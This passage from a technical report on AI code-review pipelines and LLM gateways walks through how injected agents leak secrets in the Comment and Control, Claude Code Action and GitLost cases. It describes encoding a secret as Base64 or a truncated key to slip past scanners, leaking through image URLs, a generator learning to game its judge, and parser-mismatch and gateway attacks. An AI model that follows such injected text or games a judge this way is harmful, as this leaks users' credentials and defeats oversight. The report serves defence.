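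Two changes to the judging method gave mixed results. Asking the judge for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority of five votes cut the acceptance rate of Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9 percent, but raised that of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. Leaving the question out of the prompt cut the larger model's rate on school arithmetic from 87.6 percent to zero. On open-ended questions, where a judge often needs to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent.

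Retraining the judges worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written answers, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The two judges trained on this mixture accepted an average of 0.1 and 0.8 percent of the near-empty answers, and still agreed with human graders about as well as comparable judges did.

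By November 2026 some general-purpose models rejected these answers without special training, but not reliably. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 kinds of worthless answer. Qwen3.8-27B accepted one on 1.5 percent of problems, another on 0.4 percent, and the rest never. Qwen3.6-35B marked a lone opening brace correct on 84.7 percent of problems but accepted almost none of the other answers. A team that tested it with only a few blank or stock answers could easily have missed this.

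A generator trained on such a judge's verdicts may learn to produce the worthless answers that the judge accepts. Lyu and colleagues trained a small model against seven judges, after adding worthless answers to its earlier training because it almost never produced them naturally. For each answer, they multiplied the rate at which the model produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time the first answer it exploited was the one with the highest product. That answer was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those 12 runs. A company that trains its generator this way therefore needs to test both the generator and the judge.

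A code reviewer usually has no reference answer, so none of these rates apply to it directly. Checking for malformed input is still easy. Before the pipeline calls the model, an ordinary program can reject a CV with no words in it or a source file that does not compile.

### One message, two readings

Most AI calls and many verdicts are sent as JSON, a text format made up of named fields. Under the JSON standard, field names in an object should be unique but don't have to be. A message could contain the field `verdict` twice, once with "reject" and once with "approve". JavaScript keeps the last copy, some parsers keep the first, and others return an error. Go's standard parser also ignores letter case, so it can treat `Verdict` and `verdict` as the same field. A gateway could therefore log a rejection while the program behind it, using a different parser, reads an approval and merges the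 change.

*Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) measured how often two programs interpret the same tool call differently. A tool call is a message a model sends to make a program take an action. One program, the guard, checks the call, and another, the executor, runs it. In 43 of 55 pairs of parsers in real use, the two parsers interpreted at least one repeated or disguised field name differently.

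Such disagreements can arise without an attacker. Five of six commercial models left out an optional field in all 40 of their calls to one tool. Some programs fill in a default value for a missing field and others don't, so the guard and the executor could receive different calls. Of 4,693 published tool schemas, which define the fields a tool accepts, 558 gave different results depending on the software that processed them.

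In one of the study's attacks, the guard approved cancelling a user's own flight booking, the executor cancelled another customer's, and the log recorded the approved call. The attacker had to rewrite the message in transit, as an intruder in a gateway could. An attacker who writes only the content has fewer options. The researchers did not see any of the ten models copy a repeated or disguised field name into the structure of a call, although some providers' software would have hidden a repeated name. The models did copy such names into JSON stored as text inside a single field. When they passed 84 of those calls to a guard written in Python and an executor written in Go, the two programs read 82 of them differently.

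Envoy AI Gateway, an open-source gateway, had a fault of this kind. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (May 19, 2026) explains that the gateway ignored letter case in field names, although the protocol treats them as case-sensitive. If a message named one tool in the proper field and another in a capitalised copy of that field, the gateway kept the second name and forwarded a new, valid message containing only that name. A check in front of the gateway could have approved the first tool, and the message that reached the server would have shown no sign of the change. The advisory rates the fault 3.7 out of 10, partly because the attack is difficult. Version 0.6.0 fixes it.

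Fixing one parser can introduce a new mismatch between parsers. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz describe a Go toolkit whose developers replaced a parser that ignored letter case. The new parser ignored a null character at the end of a field name, so the developers had to fix that too.

### Parse once and pass on the result

The remedy in the November study is to interpret each call once and have every later program use that interpretation:

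1. One parser reads the original message, including any field that the operator has marked as containing JSON text.
2. At every level, it keeps only the fields in the approved schema and fills in any missing defaults.
3. The guard checks the resulting object, and the executor runs that same object, which is also the one to log.
4. If the object has to cross a network, the sender writes it in a standard form that leaves no choice to the next parser. The sender then seals the object and the call's ID with a cryptographic key shared with the executor, which checks the seal before parsing. The result returns under a seal with the same ID, so nobody can attach it to another call.

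Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested this design with 7,412 crafted messages. With no defence, 361 of them made the executor run the attacker's action. Schema checks let 352 through, because a message can satisfy the schema and still be read in two ways. A guard that parsed the message but forwarded the original text stopped none of the 361. The full design stopped every crafted message and blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls.

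Each part of the defense was necessary. Keeping undeclared fields let 48 messages through on one executor, and leaving embedded JSON unparsed let through up to 148. Without the seal, repeated fields inserted in transit worked against five of six executors. Comparing two parsers before approving a call was not enough, because both could read the call the same way while the executor read it differently.

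The seal does not protect against someone who holds the key, and it protects an object only after the object is sealed. In the billing pipeline, the reviewer's answer passes through the gateway before the pipeline parses it, so an intruder in the gateway could still change the verdict. The tested version also did not check that values had the right type, so the receiving program must check this separately.

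### A strict verdict reader

The verdict reader is the program that turns the reviewer's answer into a decision, and a careless one may look for a single word. An example script in GitHub's documentation has a safety model called Llama Guard examine an agent's output, then accepts the output if the model's answer contains "safe". Because "unsafe" also contains "safe", the script would accept output that the model had flagged. The page links to a fuller implementation, but someone could easily copy the short one.

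Software that repairs incomplete answers can introduce subtler errors. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut a message off in the middle of the number 12, a parser from LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, returned a complete message with the number 1 in its place. The same kind of repair could turn a cut-off list of security findings into an empty list.

A strict reader accepts one exact form and returns no verdict for anything else. Suppose the pipeline requires this answer for the refund change:

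```json
{"review": "R-482", "commit": "9f3c2ab", "verdict": "approve", "critical": 0}
```

The `commit` field identifies the version of the code under review, and `critical` gives the number of critical findings. The reader first checks that the provider reported that the answer ended normally, rather than because it hit a length limit. It then parses the whole answer and rejects it if a field name is repeated or there is any text outside the object. The object must have exactly these four fields, spelled this way and with the right types, and the verdict must be "approve" or "reject". The review number and commit must match the ones the pipeline issued, and an approval must report zero critical findings. Only the parsed object is passed to the program that merges the code.

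| Reviewer's answer | Possible careless reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| The object above | Approve | Approve |
| The same object with "reject" and 2 critical findings | Reject | Reject |
| An empty answer | Approve, because it lists no problems | No verdict |
| "I cannot approve this change" | Approve, because it contains the word | No verdict |
| The object cut off after "approve" | Approve, after automatic repair | No verdict |
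| `verdict` twice, first "reject", then "approve" | Approve, if the parser keeps the last copy | No verdict |
| The object followed by "unless the amount is negative" | Approve, ignoring the condition | No verdict |
| An approval for an earlier commit | Approve | No verdict |

A strict reader also discards some legitimate reviews, for example when a model puts a polite sentence before the object. A retry can recover many of these. *Two-Phase Threat Detection*, a proposal for GitHub's AI check, would ask the model up to about three times to correct an answer that is neither yes nor no, then treat the content as suspicious if the retries fail. Some providers can also force a model's output to fit a schema. In the November study, OpenAI's strict mode produced complete calls every time.

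In GitHub's current check, according to *gh-aw-threat-detection*, the model submits its verdict by running a command that validates the fields and writes them to a file. If the fields are wrong, the command returns an error and writes nothing, so the model can try again. The program that reads the verdict is strict. It uses only this file and reports an error if the file is missing or malformed, though whether the workflow then stops depends on its settings. Because the program never searches the model's transcript, an approval quoted from the content under review cannot be read as the verdict.

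The format check doesn't verify that a verdict is right, so a hijacked reviewer can still submit a valid approval. The first valid verdict is also final. If a reviewer with this design runs the project's tests on the same machine, the pipeline must block the tests from accessing the command and the file, or code in the merge request could submit its own verdict.

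## How a hijacked reviewer leaks data

A hijacked reviewer can leak data as well as return a wrong verdict. To leak data, it must read hostile content, have access to something secret, and have a way to send the secret out. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta" when describing a 2025 attack. In that attack, a malicious issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or request) in a public repository made an agent reveal private information about the user it was working for.

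Automated review tends to meet all three conditions. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents in build pipelines, points out that these agents must read descriptions and comments from strangers. They also hold a repository access token and can post comments that every contributor sees.

In the billing example, the security reviewer can open any file in the repository, so it could leak far more than the merge request contains. The correctness reviewer can leak only what the pipeline puts in its prompt. Such a leak hardly matters if the attacker wrote the merge request and has already seen the code. It matters more if the attacker is a customer whose complaint ended up in the ticket, because the customer cannot normally see the refund code in that prompt.

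Data can also leak without any hostile content, so keeping hostile text away from an agent does not prevent every leak. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the leak affected more than 300 organisations and that some screenshots showed billing records. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains that developers wanted before-and-after pictures of a change, but GitHub's command-line program could not attach pictures to a pull request. The agents instead put the pictures in new public repositories and linked to them so that reviewers could see them. Glow, the security company that found the leak, traced 93 percent of cases to repositories under employees' personal usernames, which a check of the company's own account would miss.

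### The ways out

A reviewer has a way out wherever it can write, request or choose something that an outsider can observe.

| Way out | What carries the data | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Published review | The text of a comment or finding | Anyone who can see the merge request |
| Link or image | The web address | Whoever runs the server at that address |
| Tool call | A web request, search query or message | Whoever runs the service that the tool contacts |
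| Commit | A file or a changed line | Anyone who can read that branch of the code |
| Build log | Output that the job prints | Anyone who can open the log |
| Verdict | The choice between the allowed values | Anyone who learns the result |

A hijacked reviewer can leak a secret by adding an image to its review and putting the secret in the image's web address, after the server's name. When someone opens the review, their browser automatically requests the image, which sends the secret to that server. A link can leak data the same way, but someone usually has to click it.

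In 2025, Omer Mayraz used images to get data out of GitHub's Copilot Chat in an attack named CamoLeak. *Attackers used AI prompts to silently exfiltrate code from GitHub repositories* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Mayraz hid the instructions in an invisible comment in a pull request's description, and that the attack could steal source code and secrets from private repositories. VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories* gives its severity as 9.6 out of 10. GitHub fixed the flaw by stopping Copilot Chat from displaying any images.

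Read-only tools can also leak data. Fetching a web page sends its address to a server, so a hijacked reviewer can put a secret in the address and send it to any server it is allowed to contact.

A commit can leak data long after the agent has finished. One of the attempts Microsoft found in public repositories targeted a bot that could search and read a project's files and open pull requests. The attacker disguised the instructions as a request for "diagnostic telemetry", and the bot edited a documentation page to include an invisible image tag containing a script. If someone had merged the change, the script would have sent the attacker the session tokens that keep visitors logged in. The bot didn't need access to the tokens, because the published page would have collected them. Microsoft believes that the attacker was testing the method on a copy of a major open-source documentation project.

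### Comment and Control, April 2026

Aonan Guan, who disclosed the attack with the fake "Trusted Content Section", found that the same approach worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan named it Comment and Control because the instructions arrive through GitHub and the stolen data leaves the same way. Guan's account of April 15, 2026, also appears as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). Only the Anthropic tool is a dedicated reviewer. Guan attacked the Google tool through issues, and Copilot Agent writes code, but all three process strangers' text on a machine that holds secrets.

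The secrets were in environment variables, named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Pipelines often use them to supply keys without writing the keys into the code. On a build machine, a program can often read the variables of other programs running under the same user account.

Claude Code Security Review copied the title of each pull request straight into its prompt. It set no limits on Claude's tools, and Claude's process inherited every environment variable. Guan opened a pull request whose title told Claude to list the running programs and their variables. Claude returned the list as a security finding, and the tool posted it as a comment that contained the Anthropic API key and the repository's GitHub token. Both also appeared in the build log, which few people check, so an attacker could read them there and leave nothing visible in the pull request's conversation.

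Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 and said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company blocked the command that lists programs and added security advice to the documentation. Guan objected that blocking one command achieves little, because Linux exposes the same variables through files.

For the leaked Gemini key, Google paid Guan's team a bounty of $1,337, but Guan does not report a fix.

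GitHub had given Copilot Agent three further protections outside the model, and Guan got past all of them.

| Protection | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Environment filter | Removes secrets from the variables that the agent's commands receive | Other programs on the machine kept their variables, and the agent's commands could read them |
| Secret scan | Stops a commit that contains a recognisable GitHub token | The agent first converted the text to Base64, a common encoding, so no pattern matched |
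| Network firewall | Allows connections only to approved sites | GitHub is an approved site, and the data left in an ordinary commit |

This attack required a maintainer to assign the attacker's issue to Copilot. The maintainer saw only a harmless request to debug something, because the rest of the issue was in an HTML comment. Copilot then opened a pull request containing a 158-kilobyte file with four credentials in it.

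GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then showed from the agent's code that its developers had meant to filter out these variables. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500. It described the exposure as a known result of the current design and said it was looking for ways to restrict the exposure.

GitHub's default settings reduce the risk from outsiders, since a job triggered by a pull request from a fork does not normally receive secrets. Guan points out that some projects change this default. A project may well do so to let an AI reviewer check outside contributions, because the reviewer needs a key to call its model.

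### The Claude Code GitHub Action, June 2026

Microsoft reported a related flaw to Anthropic on April 29, two weeks after Guan's post. The flaw was in the Claude Code GitHub Action, a more general tool that can review pull requests, edit files and create commits. Microsoft published the details in June.

When people without write access could trigger the agent, Anthropic had this tool run the agent's commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment with the secrets removed. But Claude opened files with a separate tool that ran inside the main program, which still held the secrets. Linux presents a program's environment variables as a file, and Microsoft's test prompt had Claude open that file, which contained the Anthropic API key. Guan had warned of the same route through files after Anthropic's earlier fix.

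Claude would probably have refused to print an obvious key, and GitHub's secret scanner hides recognisable keys in places such as comments and logs. Microsoft got past both with one prompt by presenting the task as a compliance review and telling Claude to leave out the first seven characters of the key.

Depending on the project's settings, an attacker could then have leaked the data through a web request to their own server, a comment on an issue, or the build log if the project had turned on full output. These settings are in a file in the repository, so on a public project the attacker can check beforehand which of these routes are available.

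Anthropic fixed the flaw on May 5, in version 2.1.128, by making the file-opening tool reject certain sensitive system files. The fix closes the route that Microsoft found, but like the earlier block on one command, it works only if Anthropic has thought of every file that reveals a secret.

Microsoft's researchers first had an AI model attack the tool for an hour without access to its code, but this produced nothing useful. They found the flaw after they gave the model the code and directed its work themselves.

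The Anthropic keys exposed in April and June were provider keys, which a thief could use from anywhere. A stolen virtual key would have been far less useful, because it works only at one gateway and within a set budget. A company gives up this protection when it follows Anthropic's advice to connect unattended pipelines directly to the provider, because the build machine then has to hold the provider key.

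### Why a pattern scanner misses an altered key

A pattern scanner looks for features that all keys of one kind share. The Anthropic key in Microsoft's test began with the seven-character prefix "sk-ant-", followed by characters that differ from key to key. With the prefix removed, the rest looked like any other random string, and GitHub's scanner let it through. Because the prefix is public, an attacker could put it back and have a working key.

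A scanner that flagged every random-looking string would also flag commit identifiers, checksums and test data, which are common in code, and developers would soon ignore its warnings.

Comparing the output with the organisation's real keys would work better. It would have caught Microsoft's shortened key, because a long piece of the original was still there. It would have missed the Base64 file in the Copilot case unless the scanner decoded the file first. Even if the scanner could decode Base64, an attacker could describe a different encoding in the prompt for the model to use. Heaton points out, when discussing the leaked screenshots, that these scanners also don't look inside pictures.

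A pattern scanner is still worth running, since it catches keys that people paste into code by mistake. It is weak against a hijacked reviewer because the attacker chooses the form the leaked secret takes.

### GitLost, July 2026

The third case involved the contents of a private repository rather than a key. On July 6, Levi's *GitLost* described an attack by the security company Noma on GitHub's Agentic Workflows. Noma's workflow started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could post a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

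The issue looked like a note from a sales executive after a customer meeting. It asked for a change to the colour of a login page, then for the README from the public repository, and then for the README from a private one. The agent answered everything in a public comment. The text was all visible and didn't order the agent to ignore its instructions, so a filter looking for typical injection wording would have found little.

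mcp.directory's *GitLost* examined the workflow's files, which Noma had published. The agent's access to GitHub was read-only, and the only thing it could publish was a comment. One check controlled which repositories it could read, and another controlled which actions it could take. Neither compared the text of the comment with the private material the agent had just read. A read-only token prevents an agent from damaging a repository, but it does nothing to stop the agent from copying what it reads into a permitted comment.

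Several developers objected that this was not a flaw in GitHub. The workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository, but the researchers had separately given the agent a token that could read private ones, which GitHub's documentation advises against. mcp.directory agrees but replies that any demonstration has to create the conditions it tests, and that some real organisations have probably issued similarly broad tokens. The objection is right about the cause, so GitLost is not evidence that a workflow with access only to its own public repository would leak private code. It is not known how many organisations have a set-up like Noma's.

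GitHub's guardrails are harder to assess. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the plain request but complied when it began with "Additionally", apparently because the request then looked like part of an existing task. mcp.directory instead blames the separate check that scans an agent's output before publication. Levi describes the model changing its answer rather than refusing, which fits the first explanation better, although the separate check evidently did not stop the comment either. Levi gives no success rates with and without the word, and models can respond differently to the same prompt on different runs, so the word may have mattered less than the headlines suggested.

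GitHub had not released a code fix when Noma published its findings. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma had proposed a documentation note about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reported in September that there was no confirmed use of the attack outside Noma's tests. Noma ran those tests on its own repositories, and the leaked private file contained only a heading and a few words.

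In an interview for *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*, Levi described the underlying problem as a mismatch between the agent's permissions and its inputs. The agent could read private repositories but took requests from anyone who could open a public issue. A code reviewer has the same mismatch if it can search the whole company's code while checking a stranger's contribution. Under the "Rule of Two", which Microsoft recommends, no workflow should combine untrusted input, access to secrets and the ability to act or communicate externally.

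### How much a verdict can carry

All three cases depended on an output where the agent could write freely. Showing the author only a verdict from a fixed list limits how fast data can leak, however the attacker encodes the secret.

Suppose the verdict has *k* possible values. After one call the author has seen one of *k* results, and after *n* calls one of *kⁿ* sequences. The author can adapt each submission to the earlier verdicts, but each call still has only *k* possible results. To identify any one of *N* possible secrets with certainty, the author needs at least as many sequences as there are secrets:

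*kⁿ* ≥ *N*, so *n* ≥ log₂ *N* / log₂ *k*

A verdict with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. An approve-or-reject verdict carries at most 1 bit, and a whole-number score from 1 to 10 carries at most about 3.32 bits.

A key of 40 random characters, each a capital letter, a small letter or a digit, has 62⁴⁰ possible values. Each character holds log₂ 62, or about 5.954 bits, so the whole key holds about 238.2 bits. An approve-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit, so an attacker needs 239 verdicts to cover every possible key, since 238 can distinguish only 89 percent of them.

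| What the author sees | Possible values | Most bits per call | Fewest calls for the whole key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 2 | 1 | 239 |
| Approve, reject or no verdict | 3 | 1.58 | 151 |
| A score from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.32 | 72 |
| A score from 1 to 100 | 100 | 6.64 | 36 |
| A free-text review of 40 or more characters | At least 62⁴⁰ | At least 238.2 | 1 |

The file that Copilot committed in Guan's attack could hold more than 900,000 bits. An approve-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit, so sending that much data through verdicts would take more than 900,000 calls.

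Forcing an attacker to make a few hundred calls is not much protection on its own. At Cloudflare's median review time and average cost, 239 reviews in a row would take about 14.5 hours and cost the company $284. Seventy-two scores would take less than four and a half hours. But the restriction makes the attack easier to notice and gives the company time to replace the key before the attacker has all of it. Cloudflare averages 2.7 reviews per merge request, so one with 239 would stand out, though an attacker could spread the calls over many merge requests.

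### What the limit leaves out

*k* has to include everything the author can observe, and is easy to undercount. In the strict verdict format for the refund change, an approval must report zero critical findings, but a rejection can report any whole number. If the pipeline shows the author that number, a hijacked reviewer could encode the whole key as a 72-digit count and return it in one call. Capping the count at 9 leaves 11 possible results, one approval and ten rejections, so each call can leak at most 3.46 bits.

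Error messages can also carry leaked data. An attacker who can make the reviewer produce an unreadable answer has a third value to use, as the table shows. If the pipeline displays different messages for a timeout, an unreadable answer and an oversized file, each message is a separate value.

A hijacked reviewer could leak data by choosing when to finish, because the author can see when the result arrives. Under Cloudflare's 25-minute limit, an author who could reliably tell in which minute a review ended would gain up to 4.6 bits per call, more than a verdict given as a score from 1 to 10 can carry. Review times vary even without an attack, which makes the signal less reliable, and a pipeline could weaken it further by releasing verdicts only at set times.

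The calculation assumes that the reviewer follows the injected instruction and reports the right part of the key on every call. Mistakes would increase the number of calls the attacker needs. If the reviewer returned the wrong one of two verdicts at random in 10 percent of calls, each verdict would carry only about 0.53 bits on average, and the attacker would need roughly 450 calls to recover the key reliably.

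The limit does not protect short secrets. Suppose the human-resources model that scores job applications could also open the sick-leave cases. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV to give a high score if a particular employee is on sick leave and a low score otherwise. Whether the employee is on leave is a single bit of information, so one verdict is enough to reveal it.

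## How a shared gateway leaks or is taken over

A shared gateway can pass one tenant's data to another, even when no model has been hijacked and the software works as designed, because tenants may share a cache, a provider account and logs.

### Caches that match by similarity

A gateway can save money by storing a model's answer and returning it when someone sends the same request again. An exact cache does this only if the two requests are identical. A similarity cache, often sold as a "semantic" cache, also accepts requests that are close enough. A small model turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the gateway compares the new list with the stored ones. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two lists *a* and *b*:

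cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. If the result passes a threshold, such as 0.95, the gateway returns the stored answer without calling the model.

This works well for a help desk, where two differently worded questions about resetting a password should get the same answer, but badly for reviews, which have to catch small differences. Suppose the prompt for the refund change contains 500 different words and a developer replaces one of them, reversing a check on the amount. If each number in the list counted one word, the old and new prompts would have a similarity of 499/500, or 0.998. Real embeddings are more complicated, but they place texts on the same subject close together, and both prompts are about the same refund code. The new version could therefore receive the old approval without any model reading the changed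 line.

A higher threshold would not solve this, because a single line affects similarity less in a longer prompt. The reviewer's standing instructions also make all its prompts more similar. In the word-counting example, if 450 of the 500 words were instructions, two unrelated changes would have a similarity of 0.9. An attacker could exploit this by getting a harmless change approved and then submitting a nearly identical one with a harmful line.

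If tenants share the cache, a similar question from another team could also bring back the human-resources team's summary of a sick-leave case.

### A safe cache key

The cache key is the label under which the gateway stores an answer. For a review, the gateway should return a stored answer only if all five of these parts match exactly:

| Part of the cache key | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
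| Tenant | One team receives an answer based on another team's data |
| Hash of the full request | A changed line receives the old verdict |
| Model that answered | An approval from a weaker fallback model replaces a review by the usual one |
| Instruction version | An old approval survives after the team tightens the review instructions |
| Policy version | An answer that a new guardrail would block still comes back |

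A hash is a short fingerprint of the input. Nobody knows how to find two requests with the same hash under a standard cryptographic function such as SHA-256. The hash should cover the model settings and tool definitions as well as the text. The hash normally covers the review instructions too, but the separate version number matters if the gateway adds instructions after computing the hash.

When a reviewer opens files itself, its first request may contain only file paths, so that request can stay the same after someone changes the code. A pipeline that caches the final verdict under the first request would then return the old approval, so its cache key must also include the commit. A gateway that caches each model call separately avoids this problem, because the file's text appears in the next request and changes its hash.

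The strict verdict format described earlier makes caching reviews almost pointless. If each request carries a new review number, an exact cache can return a stored response only when the same call is repeated. A pipeline that retries a call because the response was unreadable would then get the same unreadable response. A similarity cache would return an approval with the wrong review number, which the verdict reader would treat as no verdict. The simplest option is to turn off response caching for review calls.

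### What response times reveal

Even an exact cache can reveal what other tenants have asked. When Xie and colleagues sent short requests to three real providers, median response times ranged from 902 to 1,175 milliseconds. A cached answer can come back much faster, so a tenant who guesses another team's request and gets an unusually quick reply learns that someone has already sent it. The guess must be exact, so short or standardised prompts are the most exposed. Including the tenant in the cache key prevents this leak.

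Providers have a different kind of caching, usually called prompt caching, which stores the model's intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt. The next prompt with the same beginning then costs less and gets a faster response. Someone guessing a prompt needs to match only the beginning, and may not need to time the response, because some providers report how many tokens came from the cache.

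Providers generally keep prompt caches separate between customers, but they treat tenants that share a gateway's account as one customer. The gateway can give sensitive tenants their own accounts, or start each tenant's prompts with a different secret random string so that no two tenants' prompts begin the same way. Either way, tenants still save money when their own prompts are cached, but no longer save on each other's.

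### Shared accounts and logs

A shared account causes a similar problem when a provider stores files or earlier responses for later use. The provider checks only that the request comes from the right account. If the gateway forwards any file ID a tenant supplies, the billing team could retrieve a CV that human resources uploaded. The gateway therefore has to record which tenant owns each stored item and check ownership on every request.

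Logs can expose much more, since they may contain complete prompts and responses. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* lists personal data, internal tickets, source code and pasted secrets among the data that real gateways carry. An engineer who opens the log to find out why a billing review failed should not be able to read the sick-leave cases. Access to the logs therefore needs the same tenant boundaries as access to the models.

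### The poisoned LiteLLM packages, March 2026

Several of the best-documented attacks on gateway software in 2026 targeted LiteLLM, probably in part because it is so widely used. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* puts its downloads at 3.4 million a day.

On March 24, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Both contained a program that stole secrets. In version 1.82.7, the program ran only when someone loaded the gateway. Version 1.82.8, published 13 minutes later, also included it in a file that Python runs every time it starts. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing that version was enough to trigger the theft.

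The attackers apparently used Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build pipeline, to get the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. An attacker had stolen a token from Trivy's pipeline in late February. Trivy's developers replaced their credentials, but not all at once, and the attackers may have seen the new ones. On March 19, according to Trend Micro, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub action to malicious code. The scanner still produced normal results while the code collected secrets from the pipelines that ran it.

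The program hidden in LiteLLM looked for more than 50 kinds of secret, including cloud credentials, database passwords and model provider keys. If it found Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers, it tried to install a back door on every server in the cluster, so the damage could spread far beyond the gateway.

A bug in the attackers' program exposed the attack by starting so many processes that machines crashed. Callum McMahon of the research company FutureSearch noticed the problem while testing a coding plugin that had installed LiteLLM as a component. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that someone used the owner's account, which the attackers had probably taken over, to close the public warning on GitHub, and that hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

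Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but Trend Micro says about three hours. At the average rate, people would have downloaded LiteLLM about 94,000 times in 40 minutes, although many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions.

### The database flaw, April 2026

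A SQL injection flaw disclosed the following month let attackers without an account read the gateway's database and possibly change it. *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), explains that LiteLLM inserted the caller's virtual key directly into the text of a database query. Anyone who could reach the gateway could therefore send database commands in place of a key. LiteLLM could have prevented this with a parameterised query.

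The flaw affected LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Clark (2026) reported in *CVE-2026-42208* that attackers began trying to exploit it within about 36 hours of disclosure. Clark's company, Sysdig, said in a passage quoted in Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208* that the attackers knew LiteLLM's database well enough to go straight for the tables holding virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's environment settings, rather than running a generic scan. On May 8, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, with a May 11 deadline for action.

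LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, and Obsidian Security notes that a secret held on the server can decrypt them. A thief who copied only the encrypted keys would need that secret to use them. The encryption does not protect provider keys that an operator has stored as plain text in the gateway's environment settings.

### From ordinary user to administrator

Obsidian Security also found three flaws that together let an ordinary user take over the gateway's server. LiteLLM lets ordinary users create their own virtual keys, and each key can carry a list meant to restrict which gateway functions it can use. But LiteLLM saved whatever list the user supplied, and one of its checks treated the list as permission, so a user could create a key that worked on administrator functions.

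One of these functions updates user accounts. It let users change only their own account but didn't limit which fields they could change, so a user could make themselves an administrator. Administrators can upload Python code to run as a custom guardrail. LiteLLM was supposed to restrict this code but left Python's built-in functions available, so the code could run any command on the server.

This exposed the master key that controls the gateway, its database password, every provider key, the credentials for connected tools and all the text passing through. The attacker could also change that text. In a demonstration, the researchers added a callback, which is code that LiteLLM runs on every request and does not show in its administration pages. A developer then used Claude Code through the gateway in a mode where a model, rather than the developer, approves each action.

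The callback replaced the provider's answer with the attacker's command. Claude Code sent the command to the approving model for a safety check, but that request went through the same gateway, so the callback altered it to make the command look acceptable. The command ran on the developer's computer, and the callback removed the evidence from the next request.

The billing pipeline has the same weakness because both of its reviewers use one gateway. An intruder in that gateway could change both verdicts, and adding a third reviewer behind it would not help.

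Obsidian reported the flaws on February 19. A patch five days later blocked the direct route by which an ordinary user could run code on the server, but the fixes were not complete until version 1.83.14 on April 25. Several functions could save the unchecked list, and the developers had to fix each one. In later versions, an administrator can still run programs on the server by registering a tool that the gateway starts locally. Obsidian considers this a design trade-off rather than a bug, and advises treating an administrator account as equivalent to control of the server.

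LiteLLM was an official target at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes four exploit chains for the contest. In July, LiteLLM announced 38 security fixes in a single update. Researchers may have examined other gateways less, so LiteLLM's record is not evidence that the others are safer.

### Making the gateway send out its own keys

LiteLLM has a function that tests a new model's settings by making a call with them. The caller supplies the provider's address and either a key or the name of an environment variable that holds one. Older versions looked up the variable and sent its value to whatever address the caller had chosen, so an attacker could have the gateway's master key sent to their own server.

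Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports attempts to steal keys this way from decoy servers. Between April 7 and June 1, 2026, the decoys received 2,721 requests from 21 internet addresses. Of these, 2,704 targeted the connection test, and all of those seemed to come from one automated tool. Another 16 tried to make the gateway fetch its server's cloud credentials, and one planted a false address in a stored model's settings. The connection-test attack worked only if the gateway had no master key or still used the example key from the documentation. Because the figures come from decoys, they do not measure how many real gateways lost keys.

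LiteLLM tried to block this kind of attack in 2024 by rejecting requests that contained a provider address, but the check did not cover nested fields. Zenity Labs found that the attack still worked through nested fields in version 1.82.0 but failed in 1.83.14.

The same kind of problem returned in August 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) describes a flaw that let any user with valid access make LiteLLM send its provider keys to a server of their choice. LiteLLM checked requests against a list of forbidden fields, but the list was incomplete and the check again missed some nested values. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) dates the first fixed releases to August 9 and the advisory to August 26. One workaround in the advisory was to turn off a setting that lets callers supply their own connection details. Crosley examined one affected version and found that the setting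 was already off by default and the faulty check ran anyway.

The flaw's severity score is only 6.5 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs an account, but on a shared gateway every tenant has one. A list of permitted fields would be safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it would reject any field the developers overlooked.

### What the study of 428 routers found

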